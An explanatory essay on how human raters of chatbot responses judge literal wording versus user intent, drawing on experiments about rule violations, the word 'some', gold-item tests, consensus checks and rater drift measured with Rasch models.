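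Nunes and colleagues explain that each hurried participant judged eight cases and each delayed participant four, to balance the time they spent. The number of verdicts implies that there were 172 people in the hurried group and 187 in the delayed group.

In their main analysis, which measured effects as odds, Flanagan and colleagues found clear evidence that time pressure weakened the effect of a rule's wording on verdicts, but no clear evidence that it strengthened the effect of the rule's purpose. Nunes and colleagues reanalyzed the data in percentage points and found both changes. Breaking the wording raised the share of violation verdicts by 66 points after a delay but by 48 points under time pressure. Breaking the purpose raised it by 24 points after a delay and by 39 under time pressure.

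These rates also show how little people agree on conflict cases when nobody has told them which reading to favor. If all eight rules divided people equally, two random people from the delayed group would give the same verdict on about 59% of the conflict cases. Two from the hurried group would agree on about 51%, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. On the clear cases, the figures would be about 90% for the delayed group and 88% for the hurried group. Agreement on the conflict cases would be somewhat higher if some rules divided people less than others.

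More guessing under time pressure would also have pulled the literal rate toward 50%. If hurried people guessed equally often on every type of case, this would explain less than one point of the 16-point fall in literal verdicts, because they still gave the expected verdict on about 93% of the clear cases, compared with 95% in the delayed group. The experiment can't rule out that they guessed mainly when they felt torn between wording and purpose.

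### Waiting, rereading and writing reasons

The groups differed in more than time. The delayed group saw all three statements again beside the question, and the researchers asked them to explain their answers briefly in writing. The hurried group answered from memory. Some of them may have remembered that Mary wanted a clean house but forgotten exactly what she had banned, which would make their verdicts less literal even if they weighed wording and purpose as the delayed group did. Having to give a reason may also have pushed the delayed group toward the wording, since "the rule says no shoes" is easy to defend.

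The last two experiments by Flanagan and colleagues roughly test whether time alone makes the difference. Participants rated violations on a four-point scale, and the researchers varied how easily a person could guess the rule's purpose from its wording. For the shoe rule, the easy purpose was to keep the floors clean and the hard one was to reduce noise. In a pretest, 78 people rated the easy purposes 78% likely on average and the hard ones 34% likely. Every version in the experiments stated the purpose, so participants never had to guess it.

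In the fifth experiment, 404 people answered without a time limit. In the sixth, 1,204 people answered either within four seconds or after the same 15-second delay and written explanation as before. The table shows how much higher people rated wording-only violations than purpose-only ones, so a positive number means that wording counted for more.

| Condition | Purpose easy to guess | Purpose hard to guess |
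| --- | --- | --- |
| No time limit (fifth experiment) | −0.22 | 0.66 |
| Within four seconds (sixth experiment) | −0.19 | 0.50 |
| After 15 seconds, with a written reason (sixth experiment) | 0.37 | 0.77 |

When the purpose was easy to guess, both hurried people and people without a time limit gave it more weight than the wording. Only the delayed group favored the wording. This suggests that the forced wait, the second reading or the written reason made people more literal, and that having more time was not enough by itself. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the groups were made up of different people and those without a time limit may have answered quickly anyway.

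The hurried group's negative number also makes guessing a less likely explanation for the earlier result. Guessing would shrink the gap between the two types of case toward zero but would not make people rate purpose-only violations higher.

A rater resembles the delayed group in at least one way, because the prompt normally stays on the screen. Some raters also have to justify their choices. If writing reasons makes people more literal, a company that asks for justifications may encourage the readings its guidance warns against. Hannikainen and colleagues found in an experiment on coordination that rewarding people for matching others' verdicts can also make them more literal.

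Participants gave less weight to a stated purpose when the rule's wording did not suggest it. Whether the person in the story knew the purpose made no difference. Participants seemed to hold people responsible for what they could have worked out from the rule. Raters may similarly give little weight to an unusual purpose, even when the user or the guidelines state it outright.

### Purposes people approve of

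Raters told to judge intent are asked to serve the user's purpose, but the first experiment by Flanagan and colleagues suggests that people are selective about whose purposes they serve. The researchers gave 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland four rules, each with either a good or bad purpose. For example, a family banned touching anyone outside the home, either to avoid a dangerous virus or to preserve its "racial purity".

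Students rated their agreement that someone had violated a rule on a seven-point scale. Their ratings rose by about 2 points when the person acted against a good purpose behind the rule, but by only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant, when the purpose was bad. If the students had been deferring to whoever made the rule, bad purposes should have counted as much as good ones. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people depart from a rule's wording mainly because of their own moral judgment.

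A rater with the same habit would judge by intent only when the user's intent seemed acceptable. For example, if a student pastes in an essay and asks for "feedback" but clearly hopes for a rewrite, a rater who disapproves might reward a response that gives only feedback, and could cite the request's wording as the reason. Most requests to a chatbot raise no such issue, so this bias is less of a concern. But for the same reason, raters may lack the quick moral reaction that, according to Flanagan and colleagues, drew hurried participants away from the wording.

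Wrongdoing that had no bearing on the rule also affected verdicts. In the second experiment, 168 students judged cases such as a blind customer who brings a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs because of unruly pets. In one version the owner treated the dog well, and in another the owner carried it in an uncomfortable carrier after surgery. Across the four rules, students gave cases that broke only the rule's wording an average violation rating of 2.60 out of 7 when the person was blameless and 4.37 when the person had done something wrong.

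The third experiment let 213 online participants rate blame and violation separately. They still gave a blameworthy person a higher violation rating (4.74) than a neutral one (4.06), but the difference was smaller than before. The samples and rating scales also differed, so the separate questions may not be why the difference shrank. Asking raters separately about instruction following and overall quality will not necessarily keep one judgment from influencing the other. NVIDIA's separate scores for correctness and helpfulness, for example, were very strongly correlated.

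### Small changes in the examples

The rate of literal verdicts also depends on which cases people judge. Nunes and colleagues had 115 people judge all four versions of four rules. Some saw cases from the earlier research, and others saw new cases written to match. In the restaurant case, the customer brings in a naughty pet monkey in the original version and a squawking parrot in the new one. Neither animal is a dog, but both disturb the other diners.

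Breaking a rule's wording raised violation ratings by 3.08 points out of 7 in the original cases and by 2.78 points in the new ones, although the researchers had predicted the same results for both sets. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036), and nobody has identified its cause. If two companies tested their raters on different conflict cases, a difference of this size between their results would be weak evidence that the raters themselves differed.

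Companies also use AI models as judges, and the models that Nunes and colleagues tested gave less weight to wording in the new cases too. Waiting made people more literal, but extra reasoning made no detectable difference to the verdicts of most of the five reasoning models tested. In Claude Sonnet 5, it slightly weakened the effect of the wording.

### Short deadlines and the word "some"

"Some elephants are mammals" is literally true, because "some" does not rule out "all". But people often take "some" to mean "some but not all", which makes the sentence false. A person's answer to "true or false?" therefore shows which reading they used. Linguists call the step from "some" to "not all" a scalar inference.

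Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested the effect of time pressure by giving people either 0.9 or 3 seconds to answer after each sentence. The sentences appeared one word at a time, at the same speed for everyone. Noveck and Sperber (2007) report in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics* that 72% of answers were literal with the short deadline and 56% with the long one. Results on control sentences, which had a clear right answer, suggest that the extra literal answers under the short deadline were not just carelessness. Participants answered 75% to 88% of each type of control sentence correctly with the short deadline and improved by only about 5 points with the long one.

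An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to a test of guidance, because Bott and Noveck told people which reading to use. The 22 participants judged about 90% of the elephant-type sentences correctly, in about 0.8 seconds, when they were told to read "some" as "some and possibly all". They judged about 60% correctly, in about 1.4 seconds, when they were told to read it as "some but not all". Saying "false" may be harder than saying "true", so the researchers ran a second version that required the same response under both instructions, and the rates were about 90% and 70%.

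People failed to follow an explicit instruction to use the implied meaning three or four times in ten, but failed to follow the instruction to use the literal meaning only about once in ten. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that guidance to look past literal wording can be harder to follow than guidance to stick to it. However, the task was quite different from rating work. The instruction to use the implied meaning required people to reject sentences that many would accept as fact, and their correct answers took only about 1 second on average in the first version and 4 to 6 seconds in the second.

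Distraction has a similar but smaller effect. In *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load* (De Neys and Schaeken, 2007), 56 psychology students judged such sentences while remembering a pattern of dots. About 21% of their readings were literal when the pattern was easy (three dots in a row) and about 27% when it was harder (four scattered dots). They judged about 93% of the control sentences correctly with either pattern. The harder pattern slowed their "not all" readings by about 0.7 seconds but did not slow their literal ones.

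Later studies support an effect of memory load more strongly than an effect of time. In *Scalar inferences and cognitive load*, Van Tiel, Marty and colleagues (2019) list three replications of the dot experiment, with 16, 26 and 106 participants. They also ran a new experiment on seven words, using pictures instead of general facts. In it, a heavier memory load led to more literal readings of "some", "or" and "try". When they added data from an earlier experiment, the effect also appeared for "might" and "most", but not for "low" or "scarce". They describe the effect as hard to detect.

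Van Tiel and colleagues based their test of time pressure on a 2008 experiment on "or" by Chevallier and colleagues. In that experiment, participants saw a string of letters containing both an A and a B, and judged the sentence "There is an A or a B". When the letters disappeared before the sentence appeared, 80% of answers were literal. The rate was 75% when the letters stayed, and 52% when participants also had to wait three seconds before answering. Van Tiel and colleagues repeated the procedure with their seven words and more than twice as many people, and found no significant effect of time for any word, including "or". However, their fast condition limited how long people saw the picture but not how long they could take to answer, so it didn't directly test the 0.9-second deadline.

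| Experiment | More pressure | Less pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules with stated purposes, Flanagan and colleagues | 55% literal (four seconds) | 70% literal (15-second wait) |
| "Some", Bott and Noveck | 72% literal (0.9 seconds) | 56% literal (3 seconds) |
| "Some", De Neys and Schaeken | 27% literal (hard pattern) | 21% literal (easy pattern) |
| "Or", Chevallier and colleagues | 80% literal (letters vanish) | 52% literal (three-second wait) |
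| Seven words, van Tiel and colleagues | No significant effect of time | No significant effect of time |

Researchers also disagree about why "not all" readings take longer. Marty and Chemla (2013), in *Scalar implicatures*, note a proposal that the extra time may go into checking whether the sentence is true, rather than into working out what the speaker meant. "Some but not all" makes a stronger claim than "some", so it may take longer to check.

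Averages also hide differences between individuals. *Some Differences in Some* divides readers into three groups: those who almost always read "some" literally, those who almost always read it as "not all", and those whose reading varies from sentence to sentence. Faster responders were more likely to be consistently literal, although this doesn't show that speed caused the literal readings. Personality and working memory did not reliably predict which group a person belonged to. If raters differ in the same way, a company would have to test them on cases where a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose to find the habitually literal ones.

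### Stated and unstated purposes

The two groups of experiments need not contradict each other. Noveck and Sperber point out that context can make a non-literal reading easier than a literal one. In their example, Henry says that Jane looks tired and suggests the cinema. Jane replies that she is tired, but not too tired to go on working. Henry's suggestion has given "tired" the sense of "too tired to work", so understanding the word in its plain sense takes more effort.

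In the similar case of Mary's visitors, participants read that she wanted a clean house just before they read her rule, so they already had her purpose in mind when they came to the dirty feet. To reach the literal verdict, they had to go back and check whether bare feet count as shoes. In the "some" experiments that used a deadline or a memory load, participants had to work out the implied meaning themselves, by noticing that the speaker could have said "all" but hadn't. A short deadline therefore cut off the check of the wording in Mary's case and the inference about meaning in the "some" experiments.

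This explanation fits the deadline effects but fits less well with the earlier experiments in which Bott and Noveck told people to read "some" as "some but not all". Those people already had the implied meaning and were still slower to apply it. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. Flanagan and colleagues varied how easy a purpose was to guess, but they always stated it. A direct test would withhold the purpose from half of the participants and compare hurried and unhurried verdicts. If the explanation is right, hurry should make people more literal when they have to infer the purpose and less literal when they have been told it.

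The deadlines may also explain part of the difference. The hurried participants in the rule experiments had spent 15 seconds reading the case before their four-second time limit started. That is far longer than anyone had in the deadline experiment on "some". A person might start with the literal meaning, think of the purpose a few seconds later, and return to the wording after rereading the rule.

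Chatbot users don't always state their purpose. The traveler packing for a Sydney summer in July did, which makes the case similar to Mary's rule. A hurried rater could still miss the conflict by forgetting that July is winter there. Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" has not said why, so the rater must infer that the user may want to talk to her. If the explanation above is right, time pressure would make raters more likely to miss an unstated purpose like this one. The overall rate of literal readings would then depend heavily on how many users in the batch had stated their purpose.

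Raters also judge whether a response complied with an instruction, a task that the rule experiments resemble more closely. For example, a user may ask for an answer of no more than 100 words so they can read it aloud in under a minute. A 104-word answer breaks the limit but probably still serves the purpose, while a 95-word answer full of long chemical names meets the limit but probably takes too long to read. The rule experiments suggest that people without further guidance would often disagree about whether each one complied.

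### Asking about features or about violations

The form of the question can also make a judgment more literal. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of collecting labels. One group of annotators answered factual questions about an item, such as whether the dog in a photo looked aggressive. The researchers then applied a rule to those answers, so an aggressive-looking dog counted as breaking an apartment building's pet policy. Another group read the policy and judged whether the dog broke it. The factual answers led to more violation labels than the direct judgments did.

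People who judge directly whether a rule was broken can make allowances that a list of features leaves out. A company that breaks "Is this response good?" into factual questions may therefore get stricter and more literal results, even if its raters answer every question honestly. InstructGPT's rating form combined factual questions with judgments. Its question about constraints was close to factual, while its question about following the correct task required judgment.

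Factual questions can still be a reasonable choice, since they may well be easier to answer consistently and a company can combine the answers however it likes. But if it wants raters to put intent first, at least one question has to be about intent, because the company can't recover a rule's purpose by combining answers that are only about wording.

### From seconds to minutes

Experiments with deadlines of a few seconds may not reveal much about rating work. A rater may spend several minutes on two long responses, and the professionals who graded work for *GDPval* took far longer. The experiments put time pressure only on the final decision, while a timer on a rating task would also put pressure on reading and checking.

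Flanagan and colleagues showed every statement for five seconds, and Bott and Noveck showed words at the same rate to everyone, so that hurried participants would read as much as the others. But a rater short of time can skim. If the clue to the user's purpose is in the third paragraph of a long prompt, a rater who reads only the final question will judge by that question and will seem to have read the prompt literally. None of these experiments measures how often raters skim like this, and skimming could easily matter more than the effects they measure.

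The memory experiments may apply better to raters, because raters often have to keep long guidelines, such as Apple's, in mind while they read. But remembering four dots is not much like remembering a set of priorities, and the effect in the original experiment was only about 6 points. Guidelines can also include an instruction to look for intent, which might more than offset the extra memory load.

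Practice could help raters too. In the dot experiment, about 76% of readings were "not all", compared with about 60% in the similar experiment by Bott and Noveck that set no deadline. Half of the sentences in the dot experiment called for this inference, but only one in six did in the other study, and De Neys and Schaeken suggest that the repetition made the inference easier. If that is right, raters would judge intent more reliably in a batch with many conflict cases than in one with few. A training exercise made up only of conflict cases would then overstate how well raters do in everyday work.

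## Gold items and consensus checks

A company can check raters with gold items, which are tasks whose answers it has fixed in advance, or with a consensus check, which scores each rater by how often they match other raters. Both methods catch people who click at random, but they can easily miss raters who judge by literal wording. An ordinary gold set contains few cases where literal wording and intent conflict, and a consensus check can penalize raters who follow an intent rule if most of their colleagues don't.

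### How gold items work

To make gold items, researchers choose tasks like those the raters will see and agree on an answer to each. For the traveler who asks what to pack for a Sydney summer in July, a company with an intent rule would mark the response that corrects the traveler about the seasons as the right choice. Some gold items go into training, where a rater chooses a response and immediately sees the official answer and the reason for it. Others are mixed into ordinary work, where they should look like any other task. The company compares the rater's choices on these with the official answers and keeps a running score. If the score falls below a cutoff, the company may retrain the rater, or stop sending them work and discard their recent labels.

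Raters can lose their jobs over gold items, so companies have good reason to pick ones with undisputed answers. This tends to exclude conflict cases, where the literal wording and the intent differ. In OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale AI filtered raters using items on which several trusted raters agreed. A conflict case would have been left out of that test if the trusted raters disagreed on it, and included with the wrong answer if they all read it literally.

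### Quality control in WebGPT

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI checked the project's 56 contractors, most of whom came from the vendor Surge AI. Candidates did a few hours of paid trial work, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and had every rater do the same ones. Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

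The paper says that OpenAI monitored these rates, but it does not say that OpenAI hid the 100 tasks among ordinary work or dismissed anyone over them. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the 100 tasks would have taken each rater about 17 hours.

When one person called two answers equally good and the other picked a winner, OpenAI counted this as half a match. Out of 100 comparisons, 60 full matches, 28 half matches and 12 opposite choices would give 74%. So would 74 full matches and 26 opposite choices, even though the raters would disagree much more sharply. Half credit also makes it less risky to avoid a hard decision, because a rater torn between a literal answer and an intended one could call them equal and lose half a point instead of risking a whole one. The 74% is therefore not directly comparable with the 77% from OpenAI's 2020 summary project, which left ties out.

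The 74% also doesn't measure how well raters judged intent. About 98% of the comparisons used questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that people go there for original, simplified explanations rather than answers they could find on the web, but they did not want raters to judge answers that way. Their instructions ranked unsupported information first, ahead of whether the response answered the core question. A rater who thought mainly about what the Reddit user wanted could have lost points for it.

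### How a good score can hide literal reading

A rater can get every conflict case wrong and still pass an ordinary gold set, as with InstructGPT's entry test. Suppose 8 of the set's 100 items are conflict cases. A rater who reads all 8 literally but gets 90% of the other 92 items right would average about 83% (0.90 × 92 = 82.8) and pass a 75% cutoff more than 99% of the time. A rater who always follows the intent rule but gets only 80% of the ordinary items right would average slightly less, about 82%.

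A higher cutoff helps only a little. With a pass mark of 87, the literal reader would fail about 91% of the time, but 12% of raters who are right 90% of the time on every kind of item would also fail. A more careful literal reader, who is right on 95% of the ordinary items, would still pass about 69% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to score the conflict cases separately. Eight items are enough to expose someone who always reads literally, because a guesser would get all eight wrong only once in 256 attempts. But eight is too few to distinguish a fairly reliable rater from a guesser. With a pass mark of 6 out of 8, a guesser would pass about 14% of the time, and a rater who is right 80% of the time would fail about 20% of the time.

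A company that wants to know whether its raters follow an intent rule has to collect or write conflict cases on purpose, because waiting for more to turn up in ordinary work would take too long. If 5% of a rater's tasks are gold items and 8% of those are conflict cases, the rater will see one gold conflict case in every 250 tasks. At ten minutes per task, as in WebGPT, that is about 42 hours of work.

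### A test made of conflict cases

A set of 20 conflict cases with a pass mark of 15 would exclude many more guessers. The table shows a rater's chance of passing, based on how often they choose the response that serves the user's purpose.

| How often the rater chooses the intended response | Chance of scoring at least 15 out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
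| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

One in five raters who are right 80% of the time would still fail the test. Doubling its length helps if the company also slightly lowers the percentage needed to pass. With 40 items and a pass mark of 28, guessers would pass less than 1% of the time, and raters who are right 80% of the time would fail about 4% of the time. If 8% of ordinary comparisons are conflict cases, finding 40 would mean sorting through about 500 comparisons, a modest effort if the company can use the set many times.

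Scores well below half are also informative. Someone who guesses should get about 10 out of 20, and will get 5 or fewer only 2% of the time. A rater who scores 3 is almost certainly applying a rule, probably the wrong one, rather than guessing. Discussing the guidelines with them might fix this faster than warning them about carelessness.

These figures assume that the answer key is right. In OpenAI's 2020 project, a single researcher seems to have picked the answer the group would have settled on about 84% of the time. If each gold answer were one researcher's first choice and right 84% of the time, even a perfect rater would have about a 9% chance of scoring below 15.

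A test containing only conflict cases would also give full marks to a rater who always chose the less literal response without thinking about the user. The set therefore needs items where the literal response is right. If a user asks for three tips in bullet points, a response that ignores the request and speculates about the user's deeper goals should lose. The graduate students who judged chatbots' use of personal information rarely missed responses that gave it too little weight, but often missed responses that gave it too much. They would have looked almost perfect on a test that covered only the first error.

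### When raters recognize a gold item

A gold item measures how raters do ordinary work only if they treat it like ordinary work. Raters might recognize one because they have seen it before, because a colleague has described it, or because feedback appears only after certain tasks. Conflict cases may be especially easy to spot. A prompt that mentions summer, Sydney and July in one sentence looks like a researcher wrote it to trick raters, while a real user's mistake may appear in the middle of a long message.

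Raters would not need to recognize many gold items to ruin the test. Suppose a rater chooses the intended response half the time in everyday work but recognizes half of the gold items and gets all of those right. The rater will average 75% on the test, and the chance of passing will rise from 2% to 62%. A rater who reads every ordinary prompt literally but recognizes half of the gold items will score about 10 out of 20, as someone guessing would, so the company would mistake a consistent misreading for carelessness.

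Companies can check whether raters recognize gold items by regularly adding new ones and comparing scores on old and new items of similar difficulty. If a rater does much better on the old items, the score probably reflects memory. Conflict cases taken from real user prompts should also be harder to spot than invented ones. Telling raters the answer to a gold item and explaining it is probably the most useful way to use the item, but it can no longer test those raters afterward.

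### Guessing what the requester meant

Raters sometimes get gold items wrong because the company has not made clear what it wants. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested a way to find such gaps before labeling begins. In the "find" stage, workers on MTurk read the instructions and search for examples whose correct label is unclear, giving each one a short descriptive tag. In the "resolve" stage, the requester (the person who wants the labels) labels some of these examples and adds them to the instructions. In the "label" stage, other workers do the task with the improved instructions.

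The researchers used questions about dogs because they seem simple. One worker responded to "Is there a dog in this image?" with a photo of a man. The researchers took it for spam until they realized that he was Dog the Bounty Hunter, a reality television star. Another worker submitted a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers learned from this that the term is also a name for small breeds. If they had written a gold item on toy dogs before learning this, they might have marked a correct answer wrong.

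For the labeling stage, the researchers wrote three questions and gave each two possible meanings, one intended to be more intuitive than the other. Workers saw the question but had to work out which meaning the requester intended. In one case, the requester wanted to train a model to avoid animals, so the right answer to "Is there a dog in this image?" was yes for wolves and foxes too. This is close to a conflict case, since a wolf is not a dog in the ordinary sense but matters for the requester's purpose. Nine workers completed each version of the task, and the table shows their accuracy.

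| Question and what the requester meant | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog: dogs of any size | 75.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| Dog: wolves and foxes as well | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Fake dog: animals often confused with dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues and objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
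| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| Toy dog: stuffed toys and robots | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% |

Without examples, workers were right 93% of the time when "toy dog" meant a children's toy but 69% of the time when it meant a small breed. Tags reduced that gap from about 24 points to 6. Workers were least accurate on "fake dog" when it meant an animal that people mistake for a dog. The paper calls this meaning more intuitive in one place and less intuitive in another, and the workers' results suggest that it is less intuitive.

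Random examples were much less useful than ambiguous ones, and they seem to have made the labeling of wolves and foxes worse. Workers who saw no examples labeled these animals as the requester wanted 37% of the time. With random examples, this fell to 15%, perhaps because ordinary pictures of dogs reinforced the ordinary meaning of "dog". With tags, it rose to 74%. The samples were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a company that illustrates an intent rule only with easy cases could have the same problem.

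Short written tags also worked better than pictures of the same ambiguous cases. Workers applied some of what they learned to cases they had not seen. In the task that counted wolves as dogs, workers who learned that a robot dog should get a "no" also rejected stuffed toys, although none of their examples included one. Accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% with no examples to 100% with tags. Companies may see smaller gains in practice, because the ambiguous examples mostly came from the same categories as the test images. The examples also gave workers the answers but not the requester's reason for them, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining a purpose would have worked as well.

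The same study shows that a majority vote can fail badly. With random examples, accuracy in the wolves-and-foxes task was 98.6% on unambiguous images but 41.7% on ambiguous ones, where the majority of nine workers was usually wrong. The overall rate of 66.4% is low because more than half of the images were ambiguous. If only 8% had been, the same workers would have scored about 94% and passed almost any quality check.

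### Rewarding raters for matching each other

Companies often can't afford expert answers for enough items, so they compare raters with each other instead. When NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2, for example, it removed raters who often disagreed with others. In WebGPT, raters agreed with each other at almost the same average rate as with researchers, so the cheaper comparison looks like a reasonable substitute.

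A consensus check enforces whichever reading is most common. Suppose that when wording and intent conflict, 80% of raters follow the wording and 20% follow the intent. On these cases, a literal reader will match a randomly chosen colleague about 80% of the time, and an intent reader about 20%. If these cases make up 8% of the work and everyone matches 74% of the time on the rest, the literal reader averages 74.5% and the intent reader 69.7%. If the company dismissed all the intent readers, average agreement would rise from 73.5% to 76.1%, and the company would probably conclude that quality had improved. If most raters initially read for intent, the same check would push out the literal readers instead.

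Raters who know about a consensus check may also judge differently. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with 5,794 people in total. In a survey across 15 countries, people tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit when deciding whether someone had broken it. This tendency varied a lot between countries because moral views of the act affected verdicts more in some than in others. Legal experts were more literal than the general public.

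The researchers also had people play a game in which two players judged whether someone had broken a rule. The players could not communicate, and they had an incentive to give the same verdict. This incentive made them more literal. The proposed explanation is that the wording is a focal point, an answer that people can settle on without talking because each expects the other to find it obvious. *Coordination by Precedent in Judicial Decision-Making* (Issina-Shorman, Hannikainen and Heintz, 2025) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. When Mary's visitor arrives in brand-new shoes, two players may disagree about how much Mary's purpose matters, but both can see that the visitor is wearing shoes.

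Applying this to paid raters is an inference, since the players were not contractors and had no guidelines telling them to judge by purpose. Such guidelines might create a different focal point. If raters know that their colleagues have all read "reward what the user meant", they may expect each other to choose the correction about Sydney's seasons. This seems less likely when the purpose is unclear, as with the user who is sick of spam and asks how to delete an email account. In that case, a rater trying to predict colleagues' choices might well go by the literal wording. Published gold answers could help by giving raters shared examples to coordinate on.

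The most common reading may also depend on where the raters live. *Breaking Rules* (Almeida, 2020) reports preliminary results from nearly 3,000 participants in 11 countries, apparently from an earlier stage of the same project.

| Tendency among the general public | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Gave more weight to wording | Finland, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Poland |
| No clear preference | Brazil, Colombia, India, United States |
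| Gave more weight to purpose | Netherlands, Spain |

The labels are somewhat rough, because Brazil narrowly missed the threshold for the literal group (p = 0.051). Still, if raters have similar habits, a consensus check could favor literal readers in a Polish team and intent readers in a Dutch one, even with the same guidelines. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 raters came from 77 countries and regions, so this is a practical question for companies that compare raters within national or language teams.

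Almeida also reports on 775 lawyers in Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States. In all four countries they gave more weight to a rule's wording than to its purpose, even in the Netherlands, where the public favored purpose. Drawing their attention to wording and purpose separately made them even more literal, but it did not have this effect on the public in most countries. Companies that hire lawyers to rate legal answers may therefore get more literal judgments, though the lawyers in the study judged whether someone had broken a rule, not whether an answer was helpful.

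People do not always agree on what a rule's wording requires either. In one scenario, the researchers designed an act to break the purpose of a classroom phone ban but not its words. Lawyers in the Netherlands and Poland thought it broke both, and those in Finland and the United States found the wording borderline. The researchers dropped the scenario from their main analysis of the lawyers. A company could similarly ask a few people what the words alone require in each gold conflict case before using it to test raters.

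### Catching careless raters

Consensus checks remain useful because carelessness is probably common, and they catch it with little effort. Pradhan and colleagues found that agreement often went along with accuracy, although the majority was sometimes wrong. Someone who clicks at random between two responses will match other raters only about half the time, far less often than either a literal reader or an intent reader would.

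The damage depends largely on where the company sets the cutoff. The table continues the example in which 80% of raters read literally, and compares each rater with one random colleague on each of 100 items.

| Type of rater | Average score | Chance of scoring below 60% | Chance of scoring below 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads conflict cases literally | 74.5% | Less than 1% | 13% |
| Reads conflict cases for intent | 69.7% | 1% | 48% |
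| Guesses on every item | 50.0% | 97% | More than 99% |

A consensus cutoff of 60% removes nearly all the guessers and almost nobody else. Raising it to 70% catches few more guessers but fails almost half of the raters who follow the guidance. A company could therefore use a low consensus cutoff to catch careless raters and a separate set of gold conflict cases to test whether raters judge intent over literal wording. It could also have a person read the reasons given by raters with middling consensus scores, since a thoughtful rater in the minority and a mediocre one can have the same score.

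## Rater drift

Suppose a company's raters chose the intended response in 70% of cases where intent and literal wording conflicted in March, but in only 60% in June. The raters may have become more literal, but the company may also have changed its guidelines or hired different people. Only the first is rater drift, in which the same rater applies the same standard differently over time. Researchers who study exam scoring have found drift repeatedly. No published study seems to have given people who rate AI responses the same comparisons again weeks later, so it is unknown whether they become more literal with practice.

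### New rules and new people

Guidelines often change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues revised InstructGPT's labeling instructions to fix confusing or inconsistent parts and to reflect a better understanding of what they wanted to measure. The instructions put helpfulness first during training but not in the final evaluations. A rater following them might therefore prefer a fairly useful answer with one wrong detail to a vaguer but accurate one during training, then make the opposite choice in the evaluations. Anyone who saw only the choices and their dates could mistake this for drift. A company can avoid this mistake by recording which version of the guidelines applied to each rating.

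A change in the pool of raters can have the same effect. If five raters choose the intended response 80% of the time and five others choose it 60% of the time, the team averages 70%. If the first five leave and people like the second five replace them, the average falls to 60%, although no rater has changed their standard.

Bai and colleagues say that the pool of crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 2022 data was not fixed and that its quality probably improved during the project. They note that this complicates judging whether weekly updates to their models had worked, since better workers may account for some of the apparent gain. The requests may have changed too, because the workers wrote their own and Anthropic discouraged repetition. Bai and colleagues thought that workers who had done the task many times might have drifted into more esoteric conversations.

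The researchers also found that workers' choices implied smaller gaps in quality between models than in an earlier experiment. They mainly attribute this to a change in how the models generated text, but suggest that the pool of workers may have changed or that workers had come to expect more after using better models, which would be real rater drift. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes a similar effect in research by Hughes and Keeling, where raters gave an essay a higher score when it followed a poor one. Showing the raters model essays did not remove the effect.

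### Separating severity from quality

In a classic experiment that Park describes, 53 people judged 300 essays, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. With this much disagreement, a rater whose average score falls may have become harsher or may just have received worse essays. The many-facet Rasch model separates these explanations. For two neighboring marks, such as 3 and 4, a simple version is

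log(chance of the higher mark / chance of the lower mark) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The model takes the quality of the student's work and subtracts the difficulty of the question, the severity of the rater and the threshold, which is how hard it is to move from the lower mark to the higher one. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. It works like a point in a reward model's scores, so a total of 1 gives the higher mark a 73% chance. *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model*, which analyzes an oral exam, also subtracts the difficulty of the task. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* notes that not every judge has to score every person on every item, which would suit AI companies, whose raters mostly judge different prompts.

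Adams and Wu (2010), in *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, applied the model to writing by 8,296 sixth-year students. Two raters, chosen at random from a team of 16, marked each piece, the second without seeing the first's marks. The harshest rater had a severity of 0.98 logits and the most lenient −1.29, with the team's average set at zero. If an average rater were equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, the harshest rater would choose the 4 about 27% of the time and the most lenient about 78%. The gap between them was nearly one standard deviation of the students' ability. These figures describe differences between raters, not drift, but they show how much a change in one rater's severity could matter.

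To detect drift, researchers let severity vary over time:

severity in week t = usual severity + change in week t

Suppose a rater marks the same 100 essays in weeks 1 and 8 and gives each a 3 or a 4. In week 1, 69 essays get a 4, so the log odds of a 4 are log(69/31), or 0.80. In week 8, 55 essays do, and the log odds fall to log(55/45), or 0.20. The quality of the essays, the difficulty of the question and the threshold have not changed, so the rater has become 0.60 logits more severe. The margin of error is about 0.58 if the marks are treated as independent, so a drop of 14 essays in 100 is barely distinguishable from chance.

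If the other raters gave as many 4s in week 8 as in week 1, the change is specific to this rater. If their marks fell by the same amount, the company should look for an amended guideline or for drift across the whole team. Researchers can miss a shift shared by all the raters if they fit the model separately for each week, because each fit resets the raters' average severity to zero.

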